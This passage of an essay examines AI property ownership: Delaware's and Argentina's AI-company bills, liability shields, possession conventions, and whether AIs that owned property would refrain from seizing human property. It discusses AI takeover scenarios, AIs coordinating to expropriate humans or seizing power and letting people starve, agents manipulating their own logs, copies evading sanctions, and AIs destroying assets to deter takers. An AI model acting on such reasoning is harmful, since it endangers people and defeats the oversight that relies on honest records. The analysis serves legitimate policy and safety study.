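As in Delaware, the AI would own nothing. The rights, duties and assets would belong to the company, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. The original bill also allowed AI agents to replace humans on a company's board. In August 2026 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, said they wanted to amend the bill to make humans responsible for each automated company. The Senate was still debating it at the start of October.

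### Ownership in the AI's own name

No country or US state appears to let an AI system own property in its own name, and several states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission didn't propose it, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but apparently passed no law allowing the robot to own anything.

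Rothenberg (2016), in *Can Siri 10.0 Buy Your Home?*, considered how American law might treat Clive, an imaginary robot with a mind of its own. Rothenberg thought the law should let Clive buy a house as somebody's agent, and also own one in Clive's own name as a corporation does, with humans overseeing the robot and shareholders receiving the profits. But he thought only Congress, not the courts, should let Clive own a house outright as a human does, because the law protects land ownership partly for the sake of people's self-respect.

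Congress currently has little political reason to do so. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood. He distinguishes the limited legal personhood of corporations, which is enough for owning things, from a fuller kind that also includes political rights.

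If a legislature let an AI own property, the AI would have the legal claim to it, and creditors or a court could take the property only through legal procedures. But the AI might not control the property in practice. Even with a bank account in its own name, it would need a machine to run on, and whoever controls its training could teach it to give its money away in gifts that would look voluntary. Ownership would protect the AI from its developer only if the law also limited what the developer could do to the AI itself and gave somebody the power to challenge such gifts. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would provide some of this protection by letting AI systems sue people who harm them.

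### The dispute over the liability shield

An AI or a company that can own things can also owe money, and critics worry mostly about who will pay. In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against making AI systems legal persons. They thought people would use such systems to avoid liability, and that the systems might violate people's rights and nobody could hold them to account. One of their examples was the International Tin Council, which several states had set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and the English courts held that the states didn't have to pay its debts.

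A firm could do the same thing on purpose. Brakel suggests that it might set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let it fail if things went wrong. Suppose the firm puts $1 million into such an entity, whose plan has a 90% chance of earning $1 million and a 10% chance of causing $20 million in damage. On average, the plan costs the world $1.1 million. But if the firm can lose only what it put in, it gains $0.8 million on average and goes ahead. The plan would stop being worthwhile for the firm only if it stood to lose more than $9 million. Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's House, told Delaware Public Media that the protection would encourage companies to use riskier models.

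Ordinary companies create the same temptation. According to Fasken, critics think it is worse in an AIC because human managers are also restrained by their consciences and by fear for their jobs, reputations and freedom. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar objection to Argentina's bill, writing that the threat of prison means nothing to an AI. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, answered in the Senate that there is no reason to think AI will be less safe than a human, according to Ámbito's *Sociedades dirigidas por la Inteligencia Artificial*. This doesn't really address Harari's point, which was about how to deter an AI that does misbehave.

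#### The drafters' reply

In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Patibanda-Sanchez says Delaware aims to define "where exactly liability lands" when an AI does something wrong, and denies that the state is trying to shield anyone. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, argues that agents are already making transactions and that no clear party is accountable for them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that a company with its own capital gives victims a definite party to sue, and that without a legal home agents will move offshore or onto anonymous networks, where no court can reach them. They also say that the shield exists only inside the trial, and that criminal and consumer-protection law still apply.

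John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted most of the bill, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that companies would take part for the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. He compared the shield to that of any LLC, whose owners aren't automatically liable for its debts. So the bill would both define who is liable and limit how much they pay. Delaware also has a financial interest in the bill, since company fees and taxes provide about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the benefit a new kind of company would bring.

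The argument that an AIC gives victims a definite target to sue is strongest for agents that nobody can trace. When a known company uses an agent in its business, victims can usually sue that company already, and moving the agent into an AIC would replace a wealthy defendant with a poorer one. But untraceable agents are the least likely to apply for a trial that requires capital, records and a named member.

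Critics may be overestimating the liability shield, though. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the member must add capital whenever the company's assets no longer exceed its debts plus the minimum, and a creditor can enforce this duty. If the AI caused $20 million in damage and a court ordered the company to pay, its debts would far exceed its assets, and the duty, read literally, would make the member supply the difference. But another provision protects a member whose company had adequate capital at the time of the harmful act. The drafters evidently intended a liability shield, but the two provisions are hard to reconcile. Jenkins (2026) notes that Ann Lipton, who writes about business law, has also questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the protection they expect.

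If courts enforced the duty literally, the company in the earlier example would no longer be a cheap way to gamble, but few firms would want such a company. If they didn't, much would depend on the minimum capital the Secretary of State set. An amount that suits a company selling computer code could be far too low for one running machinery. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

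The records the AI must keep could help a court decide whether the member had misused the company, but the AI would write them itself. Fasken mentions recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. Krista Griffith, a legislator on the subcommittee, points out that an attorney would review the logs. An attorney can check whether a log describes something illegal, but would need other evidence, such as bank statements, to find what the AI had left out.

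### Whose holding each route protects

Even a perfect liability shield would protect the member's other wealth and do nothing for the AI. The Argentine lawyer Pablo Serdán complains in El Destape's *Empresas sin empleados, dueños invisibles y justicia offshore* that his country's bill would treat AI agents as human enough to answer for damage, but enough of a thing for the humans behind them to keep the profit. He is concerned that people will escape responsibility, but the same arrangement also gives an AI very little to lose.

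The table applies the two conditions that property must meet to give an AI a reason not to contest its ownership.

| Route | Can the AI's owner take the assets in ordinary times? | Could a court seize them after an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Only key to a wallet, in secure hardware | Not directly, but it could retrain the agent or switch it off | Only if it got the key, or if an issuer could freeze the tokens |
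| Fund within the owner's property | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware's AI company | Yes, after providing for creditors | Yes |
| Ownership in the AI's own name | Not lawfully, but it could train the AI to give them away unless the law prevented this | Yes, if they were somewhere a court could reach |

The fund and the company fail the first condition, because the AI could lose everything in them even if it did nothing wrong. Both arrangements protect the human or firm behind the AI, and to some extent its creditors. Sole control of a key can protect the AI's holding from its owner, at least until the owner retrains or deletes the AI. But an AI that could copy the key to another machine might keep the money after a failed attack, so the threat of losing it wouldn't deter the AI. Ownership in the AI's own name could meet both conditions, but only with further limits on what developers may do to the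 AI, and no legislature seems close to granting it.

A company could come closer without making the AI a legal person. The law could let an independent trustee sue the member on the company's behalf, and require the trustee's consent before the member could withdraw profits, retrain the AI or dissolve the company. The AI's earnings would then be fairly safe from its owner, though a court could still seize them. Delaware's draft already includes the duties that such a trustee would enforce. But a member that agreed to this would give up most of the profit and control that made the company worth owning, so it would need a strong reason, such as believing that the AI would otherwise be dangerous to keep.

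## What would make others respect an AI's holdings

A trustee could protect an AI's earnings only if the AI's owner and everyone else had a reason not to take them. In the hawk–dove account, people respect possession when they would lose more than they gained by taking something, when both sides can see who the possessor is, and when enough people already follow the rule. Sugden's account of obligation also requires the possessor to follow the rule. An AI may meet only some of these conditions.

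### Taking must cost more than it yields

Suppose an AI agent holds a wallet worth 4, and anyone who takes it faces a penalty of 10 with probability 0.5. A taker expects to gain 4 and lose 5, so leaving the wallet alone is better. If nobody would punish the taker, the taker gains 4. A penalty of 10 protects the wallet as long as the chance of punishment is above 40%. If a court would also make the taker return the wallet, a chance above 29% is enough.

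The same penalty doesn't protect a larger holding. If the wallet grows to 20, taking it is profitable even when a penalty of 10 is certain. An AI that becomes rich therefore needs either heavier penalties or better defences.

The AI could itself make taking its holdings less attractive by destroying what the taker wants. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, gives an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He imagines a data centre full of weak AIs that know stronger ones are about to take everything they have. The weak AIs might blow up the data centre and leave nothing to steal. Daniel Filan, the host, replied that owners would make computers harder to break as the computers became more valuable. He also pointed out that an AI could use captured computers to run more copies of itself, which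 makes them more tempting to take.

An agent with the only key to a wallet could do something similar by deleting the key. Suppose breaking in costs the taker 1, and the agent deletes the key in time in four out of five attempts. The taker then gets 0.8 from the wallet on average, for a net loss of 0.2. The threat is fairly believable because an agent that is about to lose its money anyway gives up nothing by destroying it. But the threat wouldn't stop the agent's owner, who could retrain the agent first.

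People rarely have to defend their belongings alone, because neighbours, courts and police may help. An outsider who considers emptying an AI agent's wallet today has to worry mainly about the company that runs the agent. If that worry deters the outsider, it shows respect for the company's possession but doesn't tell us whether anyone respects the AI's. A better test is whether anybody would object if the company took the money. At present probably nobody would, since the law treats the money as the company's.

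People who do business with an AI might have a reason to object when someone takes its holdings. Suppose an AI owes a supplier 3 and somebody empties the AI's wallet. If a court would hear the case and the supplier had an even chance of getting the 3 back, it would be worth spending 1 on a lawsuit. The supplier doesn't need to think the AI deserves anything, but its interest in the wallet ends once it has been paid.

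Traders could also punish a thief by refusing to deal with him. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from someone and left private people free to punish him. Outlawry allowed a legal system to work without a strong state. In the paper, the outlaws are harmful AI agents. Firms and other agents would have to refuse to serve an agent that had lost its registration or risk punishment themselves. The same system could protect AI agents from thieves if its members were willing to count taking from an AI as theft.

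### Others must be able to tell who the possessor is

A stranger looking for a library seat only needs to know that the jacket on a chair isn't his, not whose it is. Most outsiders are in the same position with an AI's wallet, because the public ledger shows that an address holds coins and they know the coins aren't theirs. The possessor's identity matters more when someone has a plausible claim to be the possessor, or when a court has to decide whom to help.

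This problem arises more often with AIs than with people because an AI can have copies. Suppose an agent that holds the key to some coins copies itself to a second machine, and the two copies start to want different things. Each has the key and remembers earning the coins, so each may expect the other to give way. Whichever moves the coins first will have them. A copy made by a thief can also sign with the same key and remember the same history.

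This uncertainty also weakens the threat of punishment. In the earlier example, the taker faced a penalty with probability 0.5. If he can claim to be acting for one of the agent's copies, and a court can disprove this only half the time, the chance of a penalty falls to 0.25. He then expects to lose 2.5 and gain 4, so he takes the wallet.

#### What counts as the same AI

If the possessor is the model, meaning everything that runs on one set of weights, thousands of unrelated agents may share one wallet. If the possessor is a single running copy, the wallet could lose its possessor whenever that copy stops. Under Hume's rule of occupation, the money would then go to whoever got to it next.

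Leibo and colleagues focus on something between the two, a long-running agent that keeps a memory of its past dealings and has its own data and tools. This seems closer to what people would recognise as one trading partner, but updates still cause trouble. Leibo and colleagues describe an online community whose members consider themselves in relationships with AI companions. A companion's personality depends on both its chat records and the model that processes them, and a new model sometimes responds very differently to the same records. If a company replaced the model behind a trading agent, customers might likewise find that the agent was no longer the same, even with its records unchanged.

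Asking the AI is unlikely to settle the matter. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports on Anthropic's pre-release interviews with its model Claude Opus 4.6, whose answers suggested that it identified more with particular instances of itself than with all of them collectively. But training can change such answers, and a bank needs one that stays the same.

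Companies avoid the problem because their identity depends on a public register rather than on facts about anybody's mind. A company can replace all its directors and staff and still own the same building. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation" to make AI agents identifiable in a similar way. According to the newsletter, they think the hardest legal question after an agent causes harm will be which AI did it. If an AI were the victim, a court would likewise need to establish which AI it was.

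Leibo and colleagues use "addressability" to mean that others can identify an entity, communicate with it and make it face the consequences of what it does. Registration with a trusted authority or a cryptographic identity could provide this. They suggest registrars might record the agent's creator and a fingerprint of its code. For property, the register would also need a rule for what happens when the agent is copied. The simplest rule would leave everything with the registered agent and give a new copy nothing until somebody transferred something to it.

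#### Whether the possessor needs lasting goals

Assadi thinks property rights make no sense for current systems such as Claude Opus 4.5. He would give these rights to AIs whose desires persist across situations. Those AIs could then earn wages, make contracts and own whatever a human can.

The hawk–dove game gives one reason to agree. Suppose an AI defends its money in half its conversations and gives it away in the rest, depending on how the other side words the request. With V = 4 and C = 6, that won't deter an intruder, who yields only if the AI resists more than two-thirds of the time. An AI with stable goals is more likely to resist consistently, provided it values keeping the money.

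But someone else can provide the consistency. An infant can own a house because a guardian defends it, and the infant's own wishes hardly matter. New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017, and people speak for the river although it wants nothing. So lasting goals matter for an AI that has to protect its own holdings, but an AI with a reliable guardian could do without them. Assadi has another reason to require lasting goals. He wants property to give AIs a stake in the system, and an AI without such goals would have none.

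### People must apply the rule to machines

If an AI can defend its holdings well enough by itself, people will leave them alone whatever they think of machines. But if it depends on neighbours, customers or police to back its claim, they have to regard the holdings as the AI's. Research on how people judge ownership gives some idea of how likely they are to do so.

People often infer ownership from seeing someone use a thing. Beggan and Brown (1994) gave participants a story about two characters who claimed the same object. A picture of one character using it, such as a woman watching the television, affected who participants thought should have it. An AI that controls an account gives people nothing similar to see, although a robot carrying a tool might.

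People judge ownership by more than physical possession. In experiments with groups of 120 to 130 American adults, participants disagreed sharply about who owned an object after certain events, and didn't realise how much they disagreed. Some seemed to give priority to possession and others to people's intentions. Blazsek and Heintz (2025) argue that people judge ownership partly by inferring the mental states of those involved, because an exclusive right to use something works only if others recognise it. Someone who judges by control could accept that an AI agent with the only key has the money, but someone who judges by intentions would first have to believe that the agent has any.

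Noles and colleagues found in 2012 that by age four, children think only humans can own things. They say a person owns what we might call "the dog's bowl". This suggests that respect for an AI's holdings won't come as naturally as respect for another person's, though adults do learn to treat companies as owners.

#### Seeing an AI as owned

People may also refuse to see an AI as an owner because they see it as someone's property. Starmans and Friedman (2016) asked whether a buyer could own various beings, including humans, robots and aliens. They varied the beings' intelligence, emotions, self-awareness and autonomy, and only autonomy made a significant difference. Participants were less likely to think a being could be owned if it made its own decisions, resisted instructions and was responsible for what it did. More independent AI systems might therefore come to seem less like property.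 That wouldn't make them owners, since unowned beings, such as wild foxes, don't necessarily own anything.

Harm seems to push people's judgments the other way. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026) reports seven experiments with 2,499 participants in the United States. In one of them, an inventor called Eliza makes a human-like creature, Krugon, from parts of dead bodies. Krugon leaves the laboratory and either drowns a dog or saves one from drowning. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "Eliza owns Krugon" on a seven-point scale, and agreed more when Krugon drowned the dog.

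The researchers think people sometimes use ownership to say who must answer for harm. In the last experiment, saying that the creature was Eliza's did not correlate strongly with giving her rights over it. If people judge AI systems the same way, an AI will seem more like its developer's property when it causes damage, which is also when someone might propose holding the AI itself responsible. However, a creature made of body parts is an odd proxy for a software agent, and participants in Starmans and Friedman's experiments were less inclined to see mechanical beings as owned than biological ones.

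#### What surveys have found

The most direct survey evidence on AI property is several years old. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) asked people about a range of possible rights for AI and robots. On average, they opposed all of them except a right against cruel punishment and treatment. The right to hold assets and the right to life were the least popular. Opposition was about the same for AI and robots, and telling people that the systems would be fully autonomous reduced it only marginally.

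Support for AI rights is higher when people are asked to assume that the AI can feel. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,061 US adults about AI that can feel pleasure or pain. Roughly a third thought such an AI should have legal personhood and standing to bring a lawsuit. That is far more than the 11% in the June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, but voters in that poll weren't asked to imagine a sentient AI, and they chose between eventual rights and keeping AI as a tool.

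*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of a representative sample of 825 US adults and the 582 AI researchers whose forecasts Rost cites. The survey asked to what extent an AI system should have various protections, rights and responsibilities if respondents were confident that it had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. A strong majority of both groups wanted such a system to be accountable for its actions. Both gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and "computing rights" such as access to energy and maintenance. Even so, 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers favoured computing rights, the closest of these to a claim on resources.

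People therefore seem readier to give an AI duties than to give it rights. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to forecast public opinion once computers with experiences of their own exist. Among the 50 who answered, the median forecasts were that half of citizens would want these systems to have basic protection from harm, and 30% would want them to have civil rights beyond that.

These surveys measure what people think the law should do, which may not predict whether they would take money from an AI's wallet if nobody was looking. Researchers could measure that behavior directly by repeating Fabbri and colleagues' experiment with AI agents holding the tokens in half of the games. If people fought AI possessors as often as they fought human ones, the habit of respecting possession would extend to machines even without public support for AI rights.

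### The AI must respect others' holdings or answer for taking them

If an AI defends everything it has and also takes whatever it can from others, an intruder still does better by yielding than by fighting it. People can therefore have good reason to leave the AI's holdings alone even if it never respects theirs.

Sugden's principle of cooperation binds people to a rule as long as others follow it, so people wouldn't feel obliged to respect the holdings of an AI that breaks the rule. This matters when protection depends on bystanders reporting thefts. Suppose a well-behaved AI has a wallet holding 4, and half of all thefts from it lead to a penalty of 10. A thief expects to lose 5, so the wallet is safe. If the AI has instead taken people's money, and they are so much less willing to report thefts from it that the chance of a penalty falls to one in five, a thief expects to lose only 2 and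 comes out ahead by stealing.

An AI that sometimes takes other people's things could still keep their goodwill if it reliably paid for the damage, as companies often do. When a delivery firm's van hits a parked car, people expect the firm to pay for the repair, but they don't conclude that they can take its other vans.

#### Bundling rights with duties

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society gives to an entity because this is useful. Some are duties the entity owes to others, and the rest are duties others owe to it, which we usually call its rights. A legislature could choose different bundles for different AI systems without first deciding whether any of them is conscious. The idea of a bundle comes from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, where, for example, someone may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it.

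Leibo and colleagues take their main example of duties from the law of the sea. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country. A court can therefore arrest the ship itself and, if the owner doesn't pay, sell it to compensate the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize the money or "arrest" the software of an AI that earns enough to pay for its own computers and whose owner has died or can't be found.

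The ship also shows that a bundle can leave out any right to hold property. An arrested ship still belongs to its owner, and the court protects the victims' claims against it. But making an AI answerable could give others a reason to protect its holdings. If a thief empties the AI's wallet the day before a judgment, the victims get nothing. A government that expects victims to recover their losses from the AI therefore needs to punish people who steal from it. This reason would apply even if nobody thought the AI deserved its money, though the government might decide to hold the money itself.

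A sanction also has to reach the right AI. Leibo and colleagues warn that a punished agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the people behind a failed company may start another to escape its debts. One remedy they consider is a register that would give each agent a permanent identity and require it to deposit money that it would lose by misbehaving. The other is to let agents trade only within a network of supervisors and colleagues, some of whom would share the penalty. A punished agent would then find it harder to start again, because others would have to vouch for its copy.

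Critics oppose giving AI systems any personhood. The newsletter reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned against legal rights that might stop people from shutting down a dangerous system, and that a coalition of unions, faith groups and AI researchers has demanded "No AI Personhood". A law could require every AI to have a sponsor, a human or company that answers for it. Leibo and colleagues reply that sponsors can die, disappear or hide. Courts therefore need some way to deal with an AI that has no sponsor, but one option is for a government to shut it down and use its money to compensate anyone it harmed. The case for letting such an AI keep anything depends on whether it is useful enough to leave running.

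### What companies already have

Companies are the closest existing example of non-human owners, and they meet all the conditions that matter.

| Condition | Is it necessary? | How a company meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking costs more than it yields | Yes, if respect is to be self-enforcing | Its managers can sue or call the police |
| Others can tell that someone else is the possessor | Yes | It has a registered name, and records show what it owns |
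| The possessor has lasting goals | No, if someone else reliably defends its holdings | Directors act for it, and others replace them |
| People accept this kind of possessor | Only if protection depends on them | The law and long habit |
| The possessor respects others' holdings or answers for taking them | Not for stability, but it is for people to feel obliged | Victims can sue it, and courts can seize its assets |

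An AI that owned things in its own name could copy most of this. A register could identify it, a guardian could sue for it and courts could seize its money. Shareholders would be harder to replace. They lose money when someone steals from their company, so there are always people with a reason to defend what it owns. An AI's creditors might do the same, but only while it owed them something, and its customers only while it sold them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

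## Whether AIs that own property would respect human property

A company has to answer for what it takes because courts and police are stronger than it is. They may not be stronger than AIs far more capable than people. Such AIs would then need another reason to leave human property alone, and owning property themselves might be one.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), argues that owning property would give AIs enough reason to respect human property even if people no longer did anything useful. He imagines AIs doing all the work while people live on income from land, companies and other assets. The AIs might easily be able to take these assets, but each AI would own things too, and once some owners had lost everything, it would have to wonder whether it was next. On this view, secure property is a focal point. Owners leave each other's things alone because they expect everyone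 else to do the same, whether or not they like each other, trade with each other or are equally strong.

### The fear of being next

Property in Alaska, excluding federal land, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take it, and they would win any civil war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. People who expect to lose what they make also work and invest less, so there would soon be less to buy.

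His main historical evidence comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can explain only part of the collapse.

Assadi doesn't assume that AIs would share human feelings about property. He points out that many hunter-gatherers make a successful hunter share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. Respecting strong property rights therefore can't be a universal human instinct, and even an AI with very strange goals could have reason to do it. An AI that wanted only paperclips, for example, could earn money and buy them, which might be safer than starting a revolution.

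Suppose an AI owns assets worth 10 and would get 2 as its share of a seizure of human property. It should refuse to join if doing so would raise the chance of losing its own assets by more than 20 percentage points. If it owned 100, a rise of more than 2 points would be enough. A smaller risk of loss would therefore restrain AIs that became very rich compared with people.

Each AI's choice also depends on what it expects the others to do. If most were about to seize human property, an AI that held back would lose its share and be no safer. Respect for human property would therefore be a convention like the others, and it could collapse even if every AI would have preferred it to last.

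### Drawing the line at those who no longer work

In the AXRP interview, Filan doubted that taking people's property would frighten AIs very much. Property rights are useful because they encourage owners to work and invest, but they would not encourage people who produced nothing. AIs could agree that anyone who still did useful work would keep their property and everyone else would lose it, which would put an AI with a job in a very different position from the humans whose property it took.

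Assadi replied that better AIs will eventually replace the AI, which will then be no more useful than the humans but will still have its savings. Each generation of AIs therefore has a reason to oppose a rule that lets workers take the property of the retired.

Assadi's reply works only if AIs care about the fairly distant future. Suppose an AI expects to retire in 50 years with savings worth 10. Taking human property now would give it 2 but add a 50% chance of losing those savings, for an expected loss of 5. If it discounts future losses by 5% a year, that is equivalent to losing only about 0.4 today, so it joins in taking the property. If it expects to retire in 10 years, the equivalent loss is about 3.1, so it refuses. Rapid progress could therefore strengthen the reply by bringing retirement closer.

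Filan also suggested that progress might eventually stop. The last generation of AIs would then have no successors to fear. If the generation before it knew this, it would expect to be robbed whatever it did, and would have no reason not to rob people either. The same reasoning could apply to every earlier generation, unless nobody knew which generation would be the last. Assadi thought even an AI nobody could improve might become obsolete when tastes changed.

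His other reply was that the best AIs would still need weaker ones. Filan imagined the best AIs doing 60% of the work and weaker ones doing 40%. If the best AIs seized human property, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages because they feared their own property would be seized next. If the best AIs pay them 40 a year and would gain 5 a year from human property, a 12.5% raise would cancel the gain.

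The best AIs could avoid a strike by taking the weaker AIs' computers and running copies of themselves on them. Assadi thought this might gain them little, because an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple tasks, and the best AIs would then have to build new small models.

### Three rules that could replace the present one

Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon the present system if they gained more from another rule than they lost by switching. He considers three such rules: property for a single dominant AI, property for those who are best at coordinating, and property for AIs only.

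#### A single dominant AI

An AI that could do everything by itself would have nobody to fear and no workers to lose. Assadi agrees that his argument fails in this case but thinks it is unlikely. It would most plausibly come about if AIs improved their own software faster and faster. In the model he uses, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, this depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if the number is more than one and fades if it is less than one.

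Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that the figure has recently been above one, based on very noisy data. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement at only 5 to 10%, because it would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own training data. He told AXRP that the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad would be roughly 5 to 10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These are personal guesses, and much of the remaining danger comes from the possibility of a single dominant AI.

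*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a reply on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the question as much more open. One AI might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, or several might merge or jointly build a successor. Yudkowsky and Soares also count any number of copies working towards the same end as one AI, so a million copies of one model would give people no protection if none of them feared the others.

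#### The best coordinators

AIs that could always reach and keep agreements might not need a general rule about property, since they could agree to divide what people owned among themselves. Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate this well, because even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree. One side may be unable to prove its strength without giving away an advantage, or to guarantee that it will keep a promise. AIs could show each other their weights, but neural networks are hard to interpret. They could build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one side might hide a back door in it.

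AIs might still coordinate much better than people do. Assadi thinks people could keep their property anyway, and compares them to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may understand nothing about how Amazon organises its workers and contracts, yet Amazon doesn't take his stall. But Amazon operates under laws that other people write and enforce. If AIs wrote and enforced the laws, the comparison would be less reassuring.

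Tasmania is the closest historical case Assadi finds to a rational seizure of everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. He says its small population gradually lost much of its technology, although scholars dispute some of the details. In the nineteenth century British settlers killed many Tasmanians, and the colonial authorities moved most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where many died. Some people of Tasmanian descent survived elsewhere. Assadi emphasises that the technological gap was enormous, that the Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate for them, and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He expects AIs to join the human property system before the gap between them and humans becomes that large.

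He also points out that conquerors often left people with some of their property. Some Indian royal houses kept lands throughout British rule. According to a story he told AXRP, the Mongols planned to turn conquered parts of China into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. But people who pay taxes still produce something, so this is weak evidence that conquerors would spare people who produce nothing.

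The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They had adopted American farming methods and made treaties with the federal government, but Andrew Jackson's administration still forced them off their land. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars in the West became more costly. Yet white settlers seem to have remained confident that their own property was safe. They had little reason to fear the same treatment, because the government had chosen its victims by a characteristic they didn't share.

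#### AIs only

AIs could also decide that only AIs may own things. Assadi sees no strong reason for them to divide the world into AIs and people. Most differences between groups never lead to war, and a dispute might instead have people and AIs on both sides. He thinks people could make the division more prominent by denying AIs rights, and notes that slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people. In 1804, for example, after the revolution in Haiti, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

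This seems to be the most serious of the three threats to his argument. Any AI might become obsolete, but that wouldn't make it human. AIs would therefore have much less to fear from a rule that took property only from humans than from one that took it from everyone who had stopped working. Such a division can last, as it did under Roman law, when free Romans respected each other's property while denying slaves any of their own.

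### Hens, mice and human owners

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would find it easy to respect each other's property without respecting ours. People didn't recognise the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property of people from other cultures. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was likely to rob you. An AI that saw another AI take a human's house might likewise not expect to be robbed, especially if it could inspect the other AI's mind to check its honesty.

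Assadi, who discussed a similar objection with Filan, thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer, a point he takes from the researcher Katja Grace. People could pay ants to clean pipes if the ants understood wages. AIs can already talk to us, so that obstacle wouldn't exist. Filan replied that pigs presumably don't want to die, and people kill them without worrying that AIs will treat people the same way. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about what AIs might learn from their behaviour, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He also said that animals don't follow a rule against killing, so people aren't breaking a shared rule when they kill them.

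A human owner also differs from a hen because nobody ever treated the eggs as the hen's, while AIs that had joined the human system would have treated the house as the human's. The first AI to seize a house would break a rule that other AIs had followed, and they might reasonably worry about what else it would do. After thousands of seizures, they would learn very little from another one. The comparison with the hen therefore seems to fit a world AIs could end up in, where seizures are common, better than it fits the first seizures.

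Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the important decisions. They expect the human inhabitants to end up in control, even though nobody could predict exactly how. Salib and Goldstein's calculation for a different conflict helps show how much the mice could keep. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, and should accept any peaceful division that gives it more.

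If the AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect to get 76% of everything by fighting, so the cost of war alone would protect at most 24% for people. If people owned half of everything, they would need something else to protect the rest of their share, such as the AIs' fear for their own property. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could raise the cost of war with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked.

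Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies* calls property rights fragile because they are entries in government databases that people already often ignore. A database entry can't by itself stop a human or an AI from taking property. It protects property only when other people are prepared to act on it, and the question is whether other AIs would also act on it when an AI takes human property.

### If people remain useful

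Salib and Goldstein rely instead on AIs' interest in continuing to trade with people, which lasts only while people have something to sell. AIs could buy land or machines from people, but once people had sold those, they would need to offer work.

People might be able to sell their work even to an AI that did everything better. Salib and Goldstein explain this with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires the accountant. The accountant has a comparative advantage because he or she gives up less than the lawyer by doing the job.

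#### When chips or energy run short

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which needs somebody to maintain its computers. Whether it would hire people depends on which resource is scarce. An AI that can copy itself may never run short of time, but it can run short of chips or electricity.

Suppose the AI could do a repair with its own robots, using 10 hours of chip time and 20 units of energy. A human worker would use no chip time but would need 100 units of energy for food, heating and other needs. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI should hire the human and use the 10 hours to look for primes. If energy is scarce, the AI saves 80 units by doing the repair itself. Every living human would then be using energy that the AI wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and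 let people starve.

They hope a powerful AI might end the energy shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors, and so make chips the scarce resource again. But such an AI might also learn to make chips cheaply, and energy could then run short again.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. If a repair is worth only 60 units of energy to the AI, it won't pay more than 60, and a worker who needs 100 can't survive on that. People with savings or land could make up the difference, but only if AIs respected those holdings.

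#### Where each argument fails

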